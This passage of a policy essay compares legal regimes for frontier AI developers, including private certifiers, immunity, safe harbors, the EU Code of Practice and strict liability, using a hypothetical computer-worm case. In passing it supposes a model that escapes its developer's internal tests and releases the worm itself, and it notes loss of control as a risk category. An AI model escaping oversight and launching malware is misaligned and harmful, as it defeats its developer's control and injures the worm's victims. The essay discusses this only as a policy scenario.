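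Some secrecy is necessary, since a published list of weaknesses in a model's filters would help attackers. SB 315 lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and copying, and require them to review materials on site. An auditor who can't keep copies will find it harder to defend a critical finding if the developer disputes it. The auditor must describe the information reviewed, but the law doesn't expressly require a list of what the developer refused to show.

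The FRONTIER Act handles IVOs' access better. Developers must keep any restrictions on that access narrow, and the IVO must report any significant limit on what it could see. The Commerce Department and the US attorney general can get the unredacted assessment on request. If an official thinks the public version leaves out too much, the department must review the redactions within 30 days. The bill doesn't expressly require the developer to restore the text if the department finds that the developer redacted too much.

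## Outside standards in exchange for protection

Some proposals keep the bargain behind SB 3444 but have a licensed private body, a standards organization or a government agency write the standard. A developer that meets the standard earns some legal protection. The developer can't weaken the standard simply by editing it, but it may still be able to choose a lenient standard-setter or influence a strict one.

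### Dean Ball's licensed standard-setters

Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy at the White House, sets out a detailed version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A legislature would create a commission to license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the AI industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that chose to join and met the standards, and audit those developers once a year.

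A certified developer would be immune from all tort claims arising from other people's misuse of its models. It would lose the immunity if its conduct was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its certifier withdrew the protection because the developer broke the standard. The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, or duties under statutes such as consumer protection laws.

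Under Ball's proposal, the worm's victims could not bring an ordinary negligence claim if an attacker had used a certified developer's model to build it, but they could still sue if the model had escaped from the developer's internal tests and released the worm itself. SB 3444 did nearly the reverse, since its protection was most likely to cover a worm that nobody had told the model to write. Ball's distinction is easier to defend because a developer has the most control over models it is running itself.

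Ball compares AI developers to telephone and electricity companies, which don't pay for crimes that customers commit with their services. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse of it is foreseeable, and that no company could pay for every misuse. The comparison is weaker for the worm, because an AI developer can test whether its model writes worms and train it to refuse, while a phone company can't easily tell a fraudster's call from any other.

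Ball also thinks lawsuits are a wasteful way to compensate victims. By his figures, about half of the money awarded reaches them, compared with about 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund, but Ball's outline doesn't include such a fund.

### The origin in "regulatory markets"

Ball drew heavily on a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They first made it in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and expanded it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would set the outcomes companies must achieve, and private regulators would compete to sell companies ways of achieving them. For self-driving cars, a government might set a maximum accident rate. One private regulator might analyze data from every car to find dangerous behavior, while another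 might rely on written rules and inspections. A company could choose either one and switch later, but both regulators would have to meet the government's limit to keep their licenses. In theory, they would compete on cost and convenience rather than by requiring less safety.

Hadfield and Clark apply the idea to biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer had to hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would license only companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model could not help nonstate attackers produce certain toxins. The experts would make this requirement more specific as they learned more.

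Ball also wants private regulators to compete, but he makes joining voluntary and uses immunity to attract developers. Hadfield and Clark don't need to offer immunity because they would require developers to hire a private regulator. Ball would not give the licensing commission broad power to make rules, and he suggests that lawmakers could add outcome targets later, when they have more data about harms. His certifiers would therefore start with fewer public requirements than Hadfield and Clark's regulators, even though the certifiers' decisions would determine whether victims could sue.

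### California's SB 813 and its Ohio counterpart

State senator Jerry McNerney put a version of this plan into a California bill in 2025. Fathom, which hoped to become one of the private certifiers, sponsored the bill. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* describes the certificate as a "gold standard" seal that states could make more attractive with further incentives.

The March 2025 text of SB 813 offered a very large incentive to get certified. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) explains that anyone sued over injury or property damage would have an affirmative defense, except against claims of intentional misconduct, if the AI model or application was certified at the time of the injury. A reckless developer would therefore have kept its protection, unlike under Ball's plan or SB 3444. The defense also covered companies that used certified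 systems. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving application but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family can't sue the company or the developer.

A certifier could withdraw a certificate from a model that no longer met its requirements. The attorney general could revoke the certifier's own designation if:

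- its plan was materially misleading or inaccurate
- it systematically failed to follow the plan
- it lost its independence from the AI industry
- its methods became obsolete
- a model it had certified caused significant harm

But revoking a certificate after a disaster would not remove the defense against the victims' claims, since the defense depended on the certificate's status when they were injured. The attorney general had to decide whether each certifier's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" but could not modify the plan. Each certifier would also audit its own independence.

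At a hearing in April 2025, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. Companies that only used a certified system would get no protection. Victims could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so the amendment removed most of the protection. The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to change the type of protection in a new version. By January 2026, the bill's provisions, as listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), included no liability protection.

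By July, the bill had been amended to create a state commission, which would write a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for developers that far exceeded the minimum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) also proposed a clause making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The law that Governor Newsom signed on September 9 kept the clause but dropped the commission and both standards.

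According to the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 2028 for designating expert auditors as IVOs, but no developer has to hire one. A jury in the worm case could consider an audit that followed a standard identified under the law, though it probably could have done so without the law. The clause refers only to the fact that an audit took place, so a developer might cite one that went badly, though the victims would presumably tell the jury the result.

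An Ohio bill, H.B. 628, keeps the original bargain by creating a presumption against liability if a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) had verified the model for the kind of risk that caused the injury. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), to overcome the presumption, victims would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant had committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct and that the misconduct caused their injuries. The list includes recklessness, misleading the IVO, hiding newly found risks from it and ignoring its instructions. It doesn't include ordinary carelessness, so Ohio's presumption would protect a developer far more than the one California considered.

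Suppose the worm's developer had told its IVO that it would test for malicious code and then skipped the test. The victims could overcome the presumption by proving that the test would have prevented the attack. If neither the IVO nor the developer had mentioned the test, skipping it would matter only if doing so was reckless.

An Ohio IVO could also loosen its requirements as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change. A developer that released a model during those months might earn protection under a standard that the attorney general later found inadequate.

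### Would private regulators compete to be lenient?

The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. The history of privacy seals and children's privacy programs suggests the worry is realistic, even when a federal agency approves the certifiers.

Ball's main reply is that the government could revoke a lenient certifier's license, which would end the immunity of every developer it had certified. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax certifier, because a disaster caused by another of the certifier's customers could end its own immunity. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct. But a commission might hesitate to punish careful developers along with careless ones, and the threat works only if losing the immunity would hurt a developer more than the lenient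 standard helps it.

The threat could fail under the figures from the earlier calculation. Suppose a strict certifier requires three units of care per release, which cost $30 million, and a lenient one requires one unit, which costs $10 million. A developer planning two releases would pay $60 million under the strict certifier. Under the lenient one, it would pay $10 million for the first release. If the commission then revoked the license and the developer made its second release without immunity, that release would have an expected cost of $42.5 million. The total would be $52.5 million, still less than under the strict certifier.

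The threat would be much stronger if revocation also removed the immunity for harm that had already happened. A developer that used the lenient certifier would then risk losing its protection against $50 million of expected liability on the first release alone. If a disaster had more than a 40 percent chance of leading to revocation, the strict certifier would be cheaper. Ball doesn't specify whether revocation would work this way. In Ohio, the attorney general would have to revoke the IVO's license after a material harm, but the developer's protection would depend on whether the model was verified when the injury occurred.

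Hadfield and Clark rely more on outcome targets, which competition can't weaken if the government measures results and enforces the targets. They also expect regulators to expose rivals that cheat, and think a government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand companies. That last advantage mostly disappears for frontier AI, where only about a dozen companies have published frameworks. The small number could also undermine competition between regulators, since Hadfield and Clark doubt that several could survive in a field with only two or three companies.

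Outcome targets suit traffic accidents better than catastrophes. A government can count car crashes every month, but a lenient certifier of frontier models might have a clean record for years. The government could instead measure how often an independent team defeats the safeguards of each certifier's customers. But then it would have to develop good tests itself, which is much of the work that a regulatory market is supposed to leave to private companies.

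How private regulators are paid can also create problems. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market mathematically, warns against rewarding them only when they catch unsafe behavior. It recommends rewarding them unless they miss a danger they should have found. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking IVOs' licenses follows similar logic.

Hadfield and Clark warn against weak oversight with two examples from other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government supervision. Before the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the company properly. A legislature that creates private regulators therefore has to keep funding public ones.

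### The EU's Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer still writes its own framework, but the Code of Practice specifies much of what the framework must contain. Independent experts drafted the code in a process run by the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The Commission published it in July 2025.

A developer that signs the code's safety and security chapter must consider at least four kinds of catastrophic risk:

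- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards it plans for each tier, justify the level of risk it accepts, and leave a safety margin. The AI Office receives unredacted copies of the framework and every update, along with a report on each model the developer releases. The code also calls for independent outside evaluations, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

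This sets a real minimum for what a framework must contain, though not a very high one. The worm's developer could not meet it by promising to test wherever it saw fit. The developer could still choose a lax threshold and write a justification, but the AI Office could reject that justification. California's attorney general has no such power under SB 53. The requirement for measurable tiers also has limits in practice. OpenAI's public summary for the code still calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory", though the version the AI Office receives may be more definite.

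A developer that signs the code can rely on it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The Commission then focuses on whether the developer is following the code, and takes the developer's commitments into account when setting a fine. But under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law. Signing also doesn't give the developer immunity from victims' lawsuits.

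A harmonised standard would give a developer more protection than the code does. European standards organizations write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each one it accepts. A developer that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", so regulators assume it has met the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable models may rely on the code until a harmonised standard is available. Even then, the presumption will concern the developer's duties to regulators, not what it owes to victims.

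Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the limit is $600 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53. Four months of enforcement is too little to show whether the AI Office will reject a weak framework that covers every required topic, or how much a signature helps a developer in a dispute.

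### Minimum standards set by government

A government agency could also set the minimum, as the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to do. Unlike a private certifier, the agency wouldn't lose customers to a more lenient rival. It would still need experts, money and protection from lobbying, and Ball doubts it would get them. He notes that the federal bureau that controls AI chip exports has lacked funding and modern computers despite support from both parties.

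When California considered its commission, the state's Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could judge safety standards for fields as different as medicine, finance and cybersecurity. It pointed to established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of experts over many years. The objection is reasonable for AI in general, but weaker for a minimum standard that covers only a few catastrophic risks. That process would also be too slow for frontier AI. Hadfield and Clark describe an international effort to harmonize rules for medical devices, which began in 1992 and failed after twenty years.

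Industry influences standards organizations too. Hadfield and Clark cite research finding that industry groups supplied 60 to 65 percent of the responses to discussion papers from the American body that sets accounting standards. A government agency that makes the final decision may still depend on companies for information. Ball adds that lawyers, doctors and other professionals might lobby an AI regulator to protect their jobs, which could make its rules stricter without making anyone safer.

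OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law raises a similar concern about influence, because developers would help design the tests that the federal testing center, CAISI, would be required to run on frontier models before release. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the government could acquire the access and expertise to evaluate models itself. Khan adds that government assessments might be faster and more independent than those of a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier labs. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The plan also rejects a blanket safe harbor for severe harms as a general principle, but does not explain how liability would work. OpenAI had withdrawn its support for the safe harbor in SB 3444 only weeks earlier.

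Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stricter system that month, in which qualified outsiders would test frontier models for four kinds of risk and the government would block or reverse the release of models that failed. This would need a public standard for failing, which is difficult to write. Khan points out that researchers have no agreed methods for measuring loss of control, AI's ability to improve itself, or even abilities related to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

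A government can set numerical standards quickly, as China did. Its rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and a national standards committee had turned them into specific tests by 2024. The developer must compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. These limits are easy to check, but Hadfield and Clark consider their effect on quality and cost unknown. A model could refuse 95 percent of the first set and still help an attacker who asked in an unusual way.

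The science is good enough for a law to impose some narrow requirements, though probably not to set a precise limit on how dangerous a model may be. A law could make every developer test whether its models can write computer worms, state in advance what result would trigger safeguards, and let an outsider repeat the test. It could also set a maximum success rate for a standard set of jailbreak attempts, as long as an agency updated the set often. A developer could not meet these requirements with an empty framework, though meeting them would not guarantee safety.

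An agency can update its rules faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but it can also weaken them faster. Khan therefore wants public consultation and a reasoned basis for every change. Rules that depend only on the president are less secure. President Biden's 2023 order directed NIST to develop guidance for testing dangerous models, and the government rescinded it in January 2025. Congress could permanently require a minimum standard while leaving the technical details to an agency.

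Khan also warns Congress not to override state laws before the federal tests and standards exist. If Congress did so and the federal minimum took three years to write, California's fines could disappear at once, and developers would face neither set of rules for those three years.

### Strict liability with no safe harbor

Legislators could instead offer no safe harbor and make developers pay for catastrophes however careful they were. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill of this kind. It would apply when a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, at least $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Harms within any twelve-month period could count together toward these thresholds.

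These thresholds are close to those in SB 3444 but have the opposite effect, because victims would no longer need to prove negligence above them. Ordinary negligence law would still apply below them. The worm's developer and its victims would therefore have reason to dispute whether the damage reached $1 billion.

Only companies that train or control frontier models would face the new liability. If several of them contributed to one model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that its model acted on its own, or by making customers agree to cover its losses.

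A developer's framework would not affect its liability under this rule, so the developer would gain no protection by promising less. Gabriel Weil argues that it would also have a reason to look for new precautions. But the rule wouldn't make developers publish anything. A legislature that wanted the public to know about risks before a disaster would still need a law like SB 53.

Insolvency is a serious weakness, as in the earlier example of the developer with only $300 million. The institute's list of key provisions omits both of Weil's remedies, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near-catastrophes. Insurance may also be hard to buy. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, companies from vaccine makers to day care providers struggled to find affordable cover because courts had made their liability so uncertain. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests that developers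 might eventually share catastrophic losses through a collective scheme like the nuclear industry's. That would provide more money for victims, but careful developers would partly pay for careless ones unless contributions reflected each developer's risk.

The victims would also have to prove that the model caused the harm. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove that the developer was careless, which helps because most of the evidence of carelessness is inside the company. But they would need to connect the worm to a particular model, and the attacker may have used several or written part of the code alone. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer's records might show whether the attacker used it. If the attacker had downloaded the weights, there might be no records. A developer could also argue that the attacker would have succeeded without its model.

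The burden would probably be greatest for developers of downloadable models. Under the model bill, a developer that releases a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified copies it can't monitor or withdraw. Ball argues that even negligence law would amount to strict liability for such models, because victims could always point out that keeping the weights private would have been safer. People who think the most capable models are too dangerous to release openly might welcome that pressure, but it would also deter open releases whose benefits to researchers and small companies exceed the risk.

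Strict liability can discourage developers from releasing useful models of any kind. Suppose a release would earn its developer $40 million before safety costs and bring the public another $200 million in benefits. With three units of care, the developer would expect to pay $42.5 million for care and harm under strict liability, so it would cancel the release. Under a negligence rule that accepted three units as reasonable, it would pay only the $30 million for care and go ahead. Society would be much better off with the release, although the victims of any accident would go uncompensated. The problem is smaller for models that earn billions, and the institute limits it further by covering only catastrophes and a small number of companies.

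The table compares these options with SB 3444 and with Ohio's defense for companies that follow a named cybersecurity standard.

| Option | Who writes the standard? | Is there a content floor? | What does an outsider check? | What does the developer gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | The developer | Only a list of topics | Nothing | Immunity for the largest harms, unless it was reckless or acted intentionally |
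| Ohio's cybersecurity law | The company, following a named outside standard | Yes, but many standards let the company choose its own risk tolerance | A court compares the program with the standard after a breach | A complete defense to tort claims over inadequate security |
| Ball's plan | Licensed private bodies | Whatever the chosen body requires | Compliance with that body's standard, every year | Immunity for others' misuse, unless it was grossly negligent or worse |
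| California SB 813, March 2025 | Private certifiers | Whatever the certifier's approved plan requires | Whether the model meets the certifier's requirements | A defense to everything except intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, as enacted | No standard is compulsory | None | Depends on the audit, which is voluntary | The audit counts as evidence in court |
| Ohio H.B. 628 | Licensed IVOs | Whatever the IVO's approved plan requires | Whether the model keeps meeting the IVO's requirements | A presumption that ordinary carelessness can't overcome |
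| EU Code of Practice | The developer, following the code | Named risks and measurable tiers, but the developer proposes the limits | Compliance and adequacy, by the AI Office | An easier way to show regulators that it complies |
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, subject to federal minimum requirements | Yes, but the Commerce Department decides how strict | Compliance for large developers, and also adequacy for very large ones | No protection from victims' claims |
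| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Nobody | None, because care is not a defense | Nothing before the harm | No protection, and strict liability for catastrophes |
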